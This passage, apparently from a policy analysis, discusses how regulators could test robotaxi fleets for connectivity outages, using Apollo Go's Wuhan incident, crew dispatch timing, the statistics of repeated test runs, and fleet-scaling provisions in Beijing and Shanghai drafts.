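Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet probably fails this test because at least one man had every SOS call cut off, and none of the known messages gave passengers the police number. Some SOS calls did get through, so the outage did not test a complete loss of SOS calling.

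#### The crews

The inspector parks empty cars in safe places across the city, tells the company to treat them as stranded, and assigns each one an imaginary lane and number of passengers. Crews then have to find the cars and drive to them through real traffic. Satellite positioning data from the crews' vehicles show when each crew left and arrived.

Those positions are essential if a rule only requires the company to send someone. Without them, a company could cite promises like those made in Wuhan as proof that it met a 15-minute dispatch deadline, even if nobody arrived for two hours. Zhou waited at least 90 minutes without seeing any company staff, so Apollo Go would have failed a 30-minute arrival limit in her case.

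The 15-minute rule is also much harder to meet in a mass outage. If a crew needs 30 minutes per car, as in the earlier example, and 100 cars stop, ten crews won't set out for the last car until 270 minutes into the outage. The company would need 100 crews to set out for every car in time. It would be cheaper to make the cars stop in better places. If 95 of them get out of the traffic lanes by themselves, the ten crews can go straight to the other five.

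### What a test on one car cannot show

Testing a single car can reveal a bad design. If the car stops in the fast lane whenever it loses its connection, other cars with the same software will probably do so too. If the car passes, that is much weaker evidence about how the whole fleet would handle an outage.

One problem is that the tests include too few runs. Under Beijing's draft, a car must pass each test three times out of three, with one retest if it fails. A car that fails one run in five has a 51% chance of passing three in a row (0.8³ = 0.512). The retest raises that chance to 76% for a test with one scenario. An inspector would need to see 59 straight passes to be 95% confident that a car fails less than one run in 20.

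The draft also calls for testing 20% of the cars in larger groups. For a fleet of 100, that is 20 cars, and three runs per car make 60, just above the number needed. But that number is enough only if the runs are independent. All 20 cars may use the same software and server, so the runs can uncover a badly fitted sensor in one car but not a server fault that occurs once a year and affects them all.

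A test on one car also can't show whether cars would block one another's stopping places. Suppose a 40-meter emergency bay on a ring road has room for five cars. A car tested alone always finds the bay empty, but if ten cars lose their links on the same stretch, five have to stop somewhere else.

Such a test also doesn't show whether the operator has enough agents and crews, because a single stranded passenger reaches an agent immediately and needs only one crew. Article 18 of Shanghai's draft allows a company that is still road-testing to add identical cars after a sample check, without repeating the tests. This is reasonable for the cars' driving, but a company could go from 20 cars to 200 with the same ten crews. Robotaxi fleets may grow very quickly. Sidley's briefing includes an estimate of 500,000 robotaxis on Chinese roads by 2030. A regulator could require a new fleet test each time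 an operator doubles its fleet in a city, and after any software change that affects what a car does when it loses its link.
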